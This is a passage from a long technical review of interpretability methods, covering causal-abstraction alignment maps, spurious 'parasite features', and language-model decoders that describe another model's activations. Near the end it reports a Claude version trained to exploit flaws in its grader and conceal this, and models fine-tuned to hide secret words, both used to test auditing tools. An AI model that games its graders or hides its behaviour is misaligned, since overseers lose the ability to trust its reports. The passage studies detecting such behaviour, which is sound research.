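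A further experiment is more informative because the researchers knew which algorithm each network used. Given three pairs of objects, the networks had to decide whether the second pair matched and at least one of the others did too. One algorithm checks whether the first and second pairs both match, does the same for the second and third pairs, and takes the OR of the two results. The other checks whether the first or third pair matches, then combines that result with the second pair by AND. Sutter and colleagues trained each network to keep the intermediate values of one algorithm in designated units of its second layer, then tested that layer for both algorithms.

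| Algorithm built into the network | Algorithm tested | IIA, linear map | IIA, reversible network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ANDs, then OR | Two ANDs, then OR | Perfect or nearly so | Nearly perfect |
| Two ANDs, then OR | OR, then AND | About 75% | Nearly perfect |
| OR, then AND | OR, then AND | Perfect or nearly so | Perfect |
| OR, then AND | Two ANDs, then OR | About 65% | Perfect |

The linear map identified the right algorithm both times. The reversible network gave almost no reason to prefer it to the wrong one.

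The second set of experiments used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models read a short text that introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to". The right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and it outputs the other name. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task.

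With a reversible network as the map, IIA was perfect for untrained models of every size, including the two sizes that never learn the task. The theorem doesn't cover these models, since they violate its fifth assumption. But IIA measures accuracy on runs with a swap, and a map can convert a mixture into activations that produce the right name even in a model that gets the task wrong without a swap. Scores were lower for the two smallest models after full training. Sutter and colleagues suggest that these models' activations concentrate in a few directions late in training, which makes the necessary information harder to reach.

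They also followed the largest model through training. The model began to learn the task at around step 3,000, but an eight-layer map had nearly perfect IIA at every checkpoint, including the first. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only as training advanced. The linear map came close only at the end, and its IIA rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy. The eight-layer map's IIA therefore didn't show when the model learned the task, while the simpler maps' IIA did. Plotting IIA against the map's complexity, much as Pareto probing does with accuracy, would preserve this information.

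These maps worked on sentences they had not seen in training, but those sentences used the same names as the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested the maps on entirely new names, even complex maps failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the reversible network still scored perfectly and the linear map still scored reasonably well. The maps' success on untrained models seems to have depended on familiar names.

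### Is a permissive definition good enough?

Geiger and colleagues keep their permissive definition, which allows any re-description, despite the theorem. They have doubts about using it for explanation but see nothing wrong with using it for control, because anyone who has the map can set the algorithm's variables one at a time and get exactly the predicted effect.

People who study a network usually want to know what it will do with new inputs or after further training, as well as on the inputs they have tested. Geiger and colleagues imagine a child who can tell whether two shapes and two faces show the same relation. If she uses the general algorithm, and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, she should also succeed with shapes and arrows. If she fails, the original test did not reveal the ability it seemed to. Similarly, an algorithm explains a network's behaviour by predicting how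 the network will handle cases that were not used to find the map. Geiger and colleagues expect such predictions to succeed only when the algorithm's variables correspond to parts native to how the network works.

As evidence, they cite a 2025 study by Huang and others, which located causal variables in language models and used them to predict how the models would behave on variants of a task. One task was to say whether a price lies between two numbers, and a variant gave the price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. The models tended to be right when they had matched the new input to the algorithm they already used, and the causal variables helped predict when this would happen. Other prediction methods could fail on such variants.

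This shows that a good map can be useful for prediction, but not that a bad map would fail, because Huang and colleagues used only linear maps. The experiment with new names comes closer to showing that, since it distinguished a trained model from an untrained one that had looked just as good. This is a strong reason to test alignment maps on new kinds of input as well as on new examples of the same kind.

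Geiger and colleagues also argue that the maps in the theorem are very hard to find, but they are wrong to say that Sutter's team could not learn them even with multi-layered reversible networks. Those networks failed only for the algorithm that copies the first object. They reached nearly perfect IIA for the other two algorithms, and did so again in the language models. The difficulty of learning these maps therefore offers much less protection against false claims than their reply suggests.

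Success on new inputs doesn't rule out every false claim either. The XOR map for the copying network doesn't depend on memorised answers, so testing it on new inputs cannot show that the claim is false. The false claim that the first layer computes the parity predicts the same output for every input as the true claim that the later layers compute it.

We can distinguish the two claims by testing their predictions about further training. Suppose we remove the three-bit network's later layers and train a single linear readout on the first. If that layer had a unit that stored the parity, the readout would soon classify all eight inputs correctly. If the layer only copied the input bits, no linear readout could classify more than six correctly. The test works only with a weak readout, since another deep network could learn parity from the copied bits.

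The permissive definition is coherent and accurately describes what a person with the map can do. But in the copying network, the person controls the output by computing the parity herself and choosing a bit to match. Anyone who wants to know where the network computes parity needs a definition that takes her computation into account. Geiger and colleagues allow for such a definition, since they expect the appropriate limits on the map to depend on the system, the task and the purpose of the explanation.

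### Other algorithms and other maps

A perfect IIA would be better evidence if only one algorithm could achieve it. Sutter and colleagues report that Méloux and others showed in 2025 that several algorithms can fit the same network, and that one algorithm can fit several parts of it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that even for a fixed network and algorithm, there can be more than one alignment between them. Finding a map that works therefore doesn't rule out rival accounts, so an investigator should run the same search for the most plausible alternatives.

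Stronger assumptions can restore some uniqueness. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) considers systems whose causal graphs have a low-rank structure, which roughly means that a few hidden factors carry the influence of many variables on many others. It proves that, for such systems, a causal discovery algorithm identifies a model of the hidden factors that is a causal abstraction of the whole. To use this result, an investigator would first have to show that her network has this structure.

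Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, ask which re-descriptions preserve a correct abstraction. They divide the variables into blocks, one for each concept in the algorithm. The allowed re-descriptions can transform the contents of each block in any invertible way, and they can move variables to new positions as long as they keep track of which block each variable belongs to. The paper proves that these re-descriptions preserve every constructive abstraction built on the blocks, and that any other re-description breaks at least one.

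Their illustration has the same form as the map for the copying network. It replaces two bits (x₁, x₂) with (x₁ XOR x₂, x₂). In the original variables, an experimenter can set x₁ to 0 whatever x₂ is. In the new variables, the same operation copies the second variable into the first instead of setting it to a fixed value. The reverse happens in the copying network, where setting the supposed parity variable to 1 is simple in the new variables but requires giving h₁ a value that depends on h₂ and h₃. An investigator can check for this by writing out what her intervention does to the actual units.

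If each unit of the copying layer is a separate block, the XOR map mixes blocks and the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply. The same map counts as safe if the investigator treats all three units as one block, because it then stays inside that block. The theorem also assumes that the blocks and the correct abstraction are already known, but people use DAS because they don't know them. A map that mixes blocks can also be harmless. Zaghw and colleagues give a four-bit example that adds x₃ to both x₁ and x₂ by XOR, which leaves x₁ XOR x₂ unchanged because the two additions cancel.

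They also tried moving edits between independently trained networks. They trained a reference autoencoder (a network that compresses data and reconstructs it) and ten others on the same synthetic data. Only four of the ten reconstructed the data well enough to use. In those four, edits carried over from the reference network had nearly the intended effect, with a normalised error of at most 0.012. This is a favourable case, because the researchers knew the true factors behind the data and had matched the architecture to them.

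Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, propose a stricter form of causal abstraction that compares individual steps as well as whole runs. Each of the algorithm's rules must correspond to a particular arrangement of the network's components, and decoding the output of those components must give the same result as the rule. This would rule out some matches that hold only for the algorithm as a whole, but not the copying layer, because the XOR decoder makes that single step match the parity rule.

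For now, limiting the map is the most practical defence. Sutter and colleagues suggest using only linear maps when there is reason to think the relevant features are linear, and otherwise studying how IIA changes with the map's complexity. They lean towards linear maps because these followed the language model's progress most closely in their results, but they say they cannot justify the preference formally. They also found that IIA with a linear map was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may have learned part of the task.

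## How even a linear alignment map can supply a missing step

A linear map cannot compute the parity of copied bits, so an investigator who allows only linear alignment maps rules out the XOR map that gave the copying network a perfect score. But a linear map can still connect two things that the network keeps apart. Suppose she swaps only the first of the new variables. For any invertible linear map, the altered activations are

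h_new = h_base + [r · (h_source − h_base)] w,

where r and w are two directions that depend on the map. The product in brackets measures how far apart the two inputs are along r, and the activations then move along w in proportion. If the map is a rotation, r and w are the same direction. Otherwise they can differ, and the network need not contain any step that leads from one to the other.

### Joining an unused direction to a dormant one

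In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that even a rotation can make such a connection. Their example is a network that copies a number x from its input to its output. Its three hidden units take the values (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 times the first unit, plus 2 times the second, plus the third. The first unit varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it is 0 for every input, but changing it would change the output. Only the third unit carries x to the output.

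Suppose the base is 1 and the source is 5, so the hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). An investigator swaps the direction halfway between the first two units. Their values add up to 1 in the base and 5 in the source, so the swap adds 2 to each. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Swapping the third unit would have given the same output, so she might conclude that the first two units carry the number.

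Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, on a version of the task in which Kristi gives something to Juana. They used distributed alignment search to look for the variable that records whether the giver's name comes first or second. One search covered a feed-forward layer that seemed to contribute almost nothing to the task. A matrix compresses the values of this layer's 3,072 units to 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions have no effect. Another search covered the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table shows what share of the right name's lead over the wrong name each swap removed from the model's output. Above 100%, the wrong name is ahead on average.

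| What the researchers swapped | Feed-forward layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction, minus the part that later steps ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations | −8% | 123.6% |

Most of the effect in the feed-forward layer depended on a part of the direction that has no effect by itself. Swapping the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer. The researchers found a direction with a stronger effect even after replacing the layer's weights with random ones.

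The same mechanism may explain other researchers' finding that a small change to one layer's weights can make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, even if that layer doesn't seem to store the fact. In the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues closely matched such edits with interventions along a single direction. The interventions stopped working once they removed the part of the direction that later steps ignore.

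### Does an unused part make a direction unfaithful?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They point out that activations naturally vary in directions that don't affect the next step, so a genuine representation will often lie partly along them. Everyone agrees that the third unit in the tiny network carries the number. But when Wu and colleagues remove the part of that unit's direction that doesn't affect the next step, the swap keeps only 20% of its effect, and the output is 1.8 instead of 5. The test would therefore classify even this genuine direction as an illusion.

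However, the 20% depends on a choice of scale. If we stretch the remaining part back to unit length, the swap gives an output of 5 again. The same is true for the misleading direction, because a network with one output has only one direction that can affect that output. This test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in such a small network. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial there, since rotating the hidden layer makes the directions exchange roles. In a transformer, a similar rotation would have to mix activations from different components, which they consider a less principled way to describe the model.

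Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from GPT-2. The feed-forward swap made the model choose the other name only 4.2% of the time, which they interpret as a null result. They also say the measure in the table can exaggerate the effect, because lowering the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as removing about half of the preference. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share such a task, so one that consistently shifts the preference by half still matters.

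Wu and colleagues are right that a direction isn't unfaithful just because part of it is ignored. The result with random weights is harder to answer, because a search that succeeds in a layer with random weights can't show what training put there. The two sides are also closer than the exchange suggests. Wu and colleagues got results similar to those of Makelov, Lange and colleagues in both the residual stream (70% IIA) and the feed-forward layer (4%). Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the paper it answers (Makelov, Lange et al., 2024).

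### Activations that no input would produce

In the tiny network, the second unit is 0 on every ordinary input and 2 after the swap. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call activations outside the natural range divergent representations. They are hard to avoid. Suppose a network's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of the point (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that swapping coordinates between natural activations will eventually produce a point outside almost any shape except a box lined up with the axes. They also found divergence in language models under each of the three common methods they tested, including a version of distributed alignment search.

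Whether a divergence matters depends on the claim. It is harmless to a claim about the model's output if the difference doesn't affect any later step. It is a problem if it activates a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs, because the output may then match the hypothesis for the wrong reason. It can also change behaviour in ways that the chosen test doesn't measure.

Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a penalty that keeps altered activations close to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, the penalty lowered divergence without lowering the intervention's accuracy. A modified penalty also helped interventions work on unfamiliar inputs in synthetic tasks. They present this as a first step, and it is less useful when the model often produces the misleading activations.

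### Parasite features

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues describe that harder case. A parasite feature is a false match between an algorithm's variable and a network, made by joining two causally unrelated directions, one that distinguishes inputs and one that steers the output. Either direction may have a real use in the network.

Their thought experiment starts with an English language model that chooses "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. We copy the model and add one neuron, whose value is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the two models behave identically on every text. Even so, a linear alignment map can make the neuron control the verb.

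Suppose the model's value along its number direction is −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one, and the model outputs "are" when the value is above 0. The investigator keeps gender as the first new variable and defines the second as number minus gender.

| | Gender | Number | Number minus gender | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, "the man" | −1 | −1 | 0 | is |
| Source, "the woman" | 1 | −1 | −2 | is |
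| Base after swapping gender | 1 | 1 | 0 | are |

The swap changes gender and holds the second variable at 0, which forces number from −1 to 1. The rule that women take plural verbs comes entirely from the definition of the second variable. The altered values are also those "the women" would normally produce, so a check for unnatural activations would find nothing wrong.

The thought experiment itself uses a direction at 45 degrees to both gender and number. With our values, swapping along that direction would raise number only to 0. If the neuron ranged from −2 to 2, number would reach 1. Even a rotation can therefore create a parasite feature if the two groups are far enough apart.

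The paper proves that an invertible linear map can make such a connection under three conditions:

1. Some direction steers the output. Activations far enough to one side give one answer, and activations far enough to the other side give the other.
2. Some direction separates the two groups of inputs, with a gap between them.
3. The two directions are not parallel, and each group is compact enough compared with the gap.

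The third condition ensures that the map can use a suitable multiplier k. The map multiplies a difference along the separating direction by k and moves the activations that far along the steering direction. Both of these must hold:

k × (gap between the groups) > (largest distance of any state from the centre) + (distance of the threshold from the centre)

k × (spread within a group) < (smallest distance from any state to a threshold)

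The distances on the right are along the steering direction. The first line ensures that a swap between groups always gives the intended answer, and the second ensures that a swap within a group never changes the answer. Rotations need stricter conditions because they cannot amplify a difference. None of the conditions requires the network to connect the two directions.

As with unrestricted maps, the network must also give the algorithm's answer when there is no swap. An English model chooses "is" after "the woman", which breaks the gender rule, so for that rule the map can only make swaps between genders have the intended effect.

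### Gender, verbs and carrying

Sutter and colleagues then looked for parasite features in real models. Their map rotated the activations and then applied a linear stretch to two of the new variables, so it was only slightly more flexible than a rotation. In Pythia-1b, they trained the map on 400 pairs of sentences to make the subject's gender control the verb's number. Its effect was strong in many layers and more consistent than that of a rotation alone.

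The same thing happened in Qwen2-1.5B, where the stretched map multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 17 in the best layer, compared with 8 for a rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, both kinds of map multiplied the odds by 12 or 13, so allowing only rotations does not reliably prevent the map from supplying the missing step.

Researchers do propose that models add by carrying, though nobody would seriously propose that gender controls verb number in English. Given "The sum of 27 and 64 is", Llama 3.1 8B answers 91. If it adds by carrying, replacing the carry with its value from 18 + 11, which is zero, should change the answer to 81. Earlier work had failed to find the carry with rotations, although the model gets over 99% of such sums right. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar failure on four-digit sums. Its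 rotations gave the predicted answer on 1 of 64 test pairs in one version of a model and on 8 of 64 in another.

The stretched map made the carry control the tens digit in Llama. The researchers then trained a new map for each number from 1 to 9 to make the carry worth that amount instead of 10, and every map succeeded on at least 96.6% of swaps. The map for 3, for example, could make a missing carry lower 91 to 88. Llama surely has no rule that a carry is worth 3, so the original map's success with 10 is weak evidence that it captures Llama's rule for 10. The model may still carry in some other way, perhaps with a non-linear code.

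### Checking a learned subspace

The map can fail on some inputs even when its average score is high. *Bucketing the Good Apples* finds these inputs by testing every pair in a sample and linking two inputs if swaps work in both directions. Clusters of linked inputs show where the algorithm describes the model well. But if a parasite feature worked on every pair, the inputs would form a single cluster with every pair linked, so the investigator needs other checks to detect it.

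She can start by mapping the outputs across the learned subspace. Sutter and colleagues moved test prompts to points all over their two-dimensional subspace and recorded how the output changed. In both the gender and the carry experiments, the two groups of inputs sat apart but inside a region where the output stayed the same, so moving a prompt from one group's position to the other's did not change the output. If Llama relied on this subspace for the carry, that move should have changed the sum by ten. But the map of outputs covers only two dimensions, and the model might be using another copy of the carry elsewhere.

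Next, she can compare the direction that separates the inputs with the direction that steers the output. In both experiments they were at right angles in the learned subspace, which suggests that they have unrelated roles. The angle is only a clue, because parasite features can also join directions that are not perpendicular. Angles also depend on the coordinates, so a linear stretch can change a right angle without changing what the network computes. A more informative test is to move the activations along the separating direction alone and see whether the output changes.

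The third check is to remove the subspace. When the researchers deleted the two dimensions found for the carry, Llama's accuracy on two-digit sums fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. In ten trials that deleted random pairs of dimensions instead, accuracy averaged 99.12%, give or take 0.13 points. The subspace is not essential for addition, but it may play a small part, because the drop is more than twice that margin. This test can't be applied to the gender rule, because the model doesn't follow that rule.

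A small drop doesn't show that the model doesn't need the carry. Sutter and colleagues note that later parts of a language model sometimes compensate for a deleted component. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives another reason. Suppose a layer stores the same bit y twice, as (y, y), and a probe uses the first copy. Deleting that copy disables the probe, but a new probe can read the second copy perfectly, and the rest of the network might be able to read it too.

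Jiang found this problem in small networks trained to track the parity of a string of bits. Deleting only the probe's direction lowered their accuracy by at most 4.9%, which might suggest that they didn't need the parity stored there. He then deleted one direction after another until new probes could no longer decode the parity, or until he had deleted 100 of the layer's 128 dimensions. Four of the five types of network lost between 78% and 97% of their accuracy above chance. Deleting the same number of random directions caused a loss of at most 2.4%.

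A large drop in accuracy can also mislead. In a transformer trained to track how deeply brackets are nested, deleting one direction reduced accuracy by almost a third, but a new probe could still read the depth perfectly. The drop showed that the model was sensitive to that direction, but not what would happen if the depth were missing. Jiang therefore recommends training a new probe after every deletion. Even his longer procedure removes only what linear probes can find, so a non-linear code might remain.

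The Llama test deleted two of 4,096 dimensions, so it supports a claim about those two dimensions but not about the carry in general. Even that claim is limited, because a model might use two copies of a variable and still work with only one of them.

Finally, a researcher can run the same search for a feature that the model is known to use. For ordinary subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1b, singular and plural subjects lay inside the regions that produced singular and plural verbs, and the separating and steering directions aligned. This shows that the pattern in the other two experiments wasn't just a product of the plotting method. The comparison is less useful if the known feature is encoded more simply than the one under study, because a genuine but complicated feature could then look suspicious.

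She should also search for a connection that the model almost certainly lacks. Sutter and colleagues gave Llama short reviews and trained a map to make each review's subject, food or entertainment, control whether the model called the review positive or negative. On nouns and adjectives that weren't used to train the map, swapping the subject raised the odds of the intended label over the other about 37-fold. Testing on new words therefore doesn't rule out a parasite feature, because the model sorts the new nouns into food and entertainment too.

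## When the decoder is itself a language model

Some researchers use a second language model as the decoder. They insert the target model's activations into it, and it describes them or answers questions about them in plain English. Unlike a probe, such a decoder doesn't need a new set of labelled examples for every property. But it has billions of parameters and a great deal of stored information, so it can do far more of the computation itself than a linear map can. If an investigator gives it the copying layer's eight activations and asks whether the number of 1s is odd, a correct answer may show only that the decoder can count.

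### From Patchscopes to activation oracles

*Patchscopes* (2024) introduced the simplest version, which usually needs no training. The investigator runs the target model on a text and copies the activations at one word and one layer. She then runs a second model on a prompt such as "The name of the city is" and overwrites its activations at a chosen position with the copied ones. The second model's continuation of the prompt is the decoding. The two models are usually identical, so the second can use the copied activations without converting them.

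Even an identical model has never received activations this way in training, and it often misreads them. LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced later in 2024, therefore trains the decoder. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes LatentQA's training data as triples of activations, a question and an answer. The activations come from a target model prompted to have some attribute. For example, if the target is prompted to talk like a pirate, the question might be about its tone.

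*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) broadened the training. An activation oracle (unrelated to the oracles of complexity theory) is a copy of the target with a small set of extra weights, trained on about a million examples of three kinds. Some are LatentQA questions, and others are yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive. In the rest, the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations.

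Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on secrets fine-tuned into the target. In one test, based on the game Taboo, the target hints at a word but never states it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations.

Later systems accept more activations or more kinds of target model. The oracle in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) receives activations from every layer of the target at once. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) uses one decoder for models from different families and trains a small adapter for each.

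### Descriptions that have to reproduce the activations

To train an oracle, researchers need questions whose answers they already know. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this requirement by training two models together. The verbalizer turns a list of activations into a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor turns the paragraphs back into activations. Both first learn from summaries of texts written by Anthropic's model Claude. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer when the reconstructor's activations are close to the originals. The score is

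1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error from always guessing the mean activations),

and the systems they evaluated reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A description can score well and still be wrong in its details. When the target model reads a text about a royal dynasty, the verbalizer may name a king of that dynasty whom the text never mentions. The name may come from the verbalizer's own knowledge, but it could also come from the activations, since the target model may associate that king with the dynasty. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) used the reconstructor to measure how closely descriptions fitted the activations. In all 320 comparisons, the right description fitted better than a description of activations from another conversation. But it fitted better than a copy of itself with one claim made false in only 60% of 35 comparisons, which is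 hard to distinguish from chance.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also finds that models can pass the reconstruction test by conveying the gist or by using private codes. It addresses this by training the target model so that chosen information becomes easy to decode. This may help people oversee the retrained model, but it doesn't show what the original model computed.

### Correct answers without any activations

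Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) asked in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* whether these decoders reveal anything that the target's input does not. (This is not the team that trained Othello-GPT.) They began with an earlier benchmark covering six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency. In the currency task, the target reads a text that mentions a country, and the decoder has to name the country's currency from the target's activations. For comparison, they gave an ordinary copy of the same model the text and the question, but no activations.

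With Llama 3.1 8B, the LatentQA decoder and the text-only model were each right 64% of the time, while Patchscopes was right 38% of the time. With Ministral 8B, the text-only model was right 68% of the time, LatentQA 61%, and Patchscopes 27%. A high score on this benchmark is therefore no evidence that a decoder extracts information beyond what is in the text.

But the decoder never received the text, so Li and colleagues tested whether it could have recovered the text from the activations. They trained another model to reconstruct the input from the activations of Llama's layer 15 and gave the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama. Averaged over the six kinds of fact, Llama's answers were again right 64% of the time. Recovering the text would therefore be enough to reach this accuracy, though the result doesn't prove that the LatentQA decoder works this way.

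They then gave the target knowledge that the decoder lacked. They made up people with six attributes each, including a country, a favourite food and a favourite sport, and fine-tuned the target on biographies and interviews about them. In the first version, the attributes were typical for someone with that name. In the second, they shuffled the attributes between people, and in the third, they invented both the names and the attributes. The table gives the average accuracy over all six attributes.

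| What the target had learned | Text only | Patchscopes | LatentQA decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes typical for the name | 15% | 23% | 33% |
| Shuffled attributes | 1% | 12% | 4% |
| Invented names and attributes | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The decoders did well only when they could guess from the name. Most of Patchscopes's 12% comes from sports and board games, which have few possible answers. Patchscopes also produces one answer for each of the decoder's layers and is scored as correct if any of those answers is correct. When the target had learned the shuffled attributes, the decoders' answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones.

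Li and colleagues also tried the reverse, teaching the invented facts to the decoder but not to the target. A decoder that only translated the target's activations could not have recovered these facts. Yet the LatentQA decoder averaged 27%, about the same as the 24% it averaged when both models had learned the facts. Some of this score probably came from guessing, because each attribute had at most ten possible values in this version and the decoder had learned them all.

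The experiments show that decoders can supply answers themselves, but the zeros in the table don't establish that the decoders ignored answers present in the target's activations. The activations may not have contained those answers, because a model can learn a fact without retrieving it every time it processes a name. In the version with at most ten values, linear probes on the activations were right only 18% to 38% of the time.

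### Secrets that only the target has

Li and colleagues propose testing decoders on facts that only the target was trained on, either through fine-tuning or because the decoder's training data end earlier. They also suggest collecting questions that the two models answer differently. If the decoder changes its answer when it receives the target's activations, it is probably reading them.

Karvonen and colleagues took up the first idea with their own 100 made-up people. The target, a fine-tuned copy of the original model, read only "My name is" and a name, and the oracle had to give the person's attributes. The oracle had trained on activations from the original model but not from the copy. On the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained decoder to about 14% for the full oracle. With Claude Haiku 3.5 it was 35%. These scores are low, but neither the input text nor the oracle's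 own knowledge contained the answers.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a cleaner comparison. For each of four base models, it uses three models, each trained to conceal a different word ("moon", "ship" or "snow"). The verbalizer was trained only on the base model, yet its output included the concealed word at 14% to 27% of positions and another model's word at no more than 2.8%. The user's message was the same for all three models, so neither the message nor the verbalizer's knowledge can explain why the word changed with the target model.

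A model's secret is a good test of a decoder only if the decoder's own weights don't contain it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that graded it, and to hide that it was doing so. Automated auditors with a verbalizer could discover this motive without access to the training data. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of the same model, so its weights already contained the secret. The result shows the method is useful for audits, but it doesn't show whether the information came from the activations or the decoder.

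Decoders have been less helpful with behaviour that nobody planted. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, gave a target maths problems that were either complete or missing a necessary number. They took activations from neutral phrases that occurred in both cases, such as "That means we only need to". If the oracle extracted more than the words from these activations, it should have distinguished the two cases, but it gave the same classification for 53 of 54 phrases. It did better when they pushed the target's activations slightly towards the concept of a pirate, detecting the change while the target's text still looked normal to another language model.

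*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) tested whether decoders help predict the effects of editing a prompt. For example, Gemma misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 of 30. An AI agent predicted such effects from the transcript, either alone or with the help of an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of the three improved its predictions. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they explicitly linked the two for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

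Better training may narrow this gap. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) had a language model split a target model's written reasoning in two and write questions about the second part that were hard to answer from the text of the first. Training on these questions, along with other changes, raised the oracle's score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. They caution that oracles still often make things up, and that reading the target's written reasoning is often just as informative.

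### Which of the earlier checks still work

The raw-input baseline still works, provided the text-only model interprets text as well as the decoder does. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen3-8B was more accurate when given a verbalizer's descriptions of its activations than when given the text itself. They conclude that the model has latent knowledge it can't report.

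But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so the text contained clues that a stronger model could find. The verbalizer had also trained on descriptions written by another Claude model, and may have learned from them to draw inferences that an ordinary Qwen3-8B doesn't. A fairer baseline would train a second copy of Qwen3-8B the same way, with text as input instead of activations. Li and colleagues trained a copy of Llama this way for some of their comparisons.

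An investigator can measure what the decoder already knows by asking it the same questions without the target's activations. Jakkli and colleagues did this with Qwen models, which know about topics that are politically sensitive in China but avoid discussing them. A decoder made from Qwen revealed the censored facts more readily without the target's activations than with them. The decoder's training had apparently weakened the censorship, so its answers were not evidence about the target's state.

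A researcher can also train the same decoder on activations from a target model with random weights. Such a target has learned no facts, but its activations may still preserve the input text. If the decoder does equally well, the trained target's knowledge isn't needed to explain the decoder's score. When the test is for a planted secret, a better control is the same target before it learned the secret.

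Interventions are harder to interpret because the reconstructor is a language model too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a description suggesting that Claude planned to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions to activations, and pushed Claude's activations along the difference. Claude's rhyme changed as intended about half the time. So the reconstructor can turn words into a push that changes Claude's output, but it might have done so even if the verbalizer had guessed the plan from the context.

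Codelength no longer measures how much the decoder contributes when the decoder is a language model. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob 600 facts about made-up people, where each fact has ten possible values. Without a decoder, this would take about 2,000 bits. If she has to send an 8-billion-parameter decoder at 16 bits per parameter, her message grows by 128 billion bits, while the activations can save her at most the original 2,000. If Bob already has the decoder, the information stored in it adds nothing to the message, even though producing it took other people's data and computing time. A decoder that already stores every country's currency would then give a very short codelength for currencies, whatever the target had computed.

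Alice can still compare two codelengths that use the same pretrained decoder, one given the target's activations and the text, the other given only the text. Neither codelength counts the decoder's prior knowledge, so its effect largely cancels out. If the codelength is shorter with the activations, they have made the labels easier for that decoder to learn, but the decoder may still have done most of the remaining computation.
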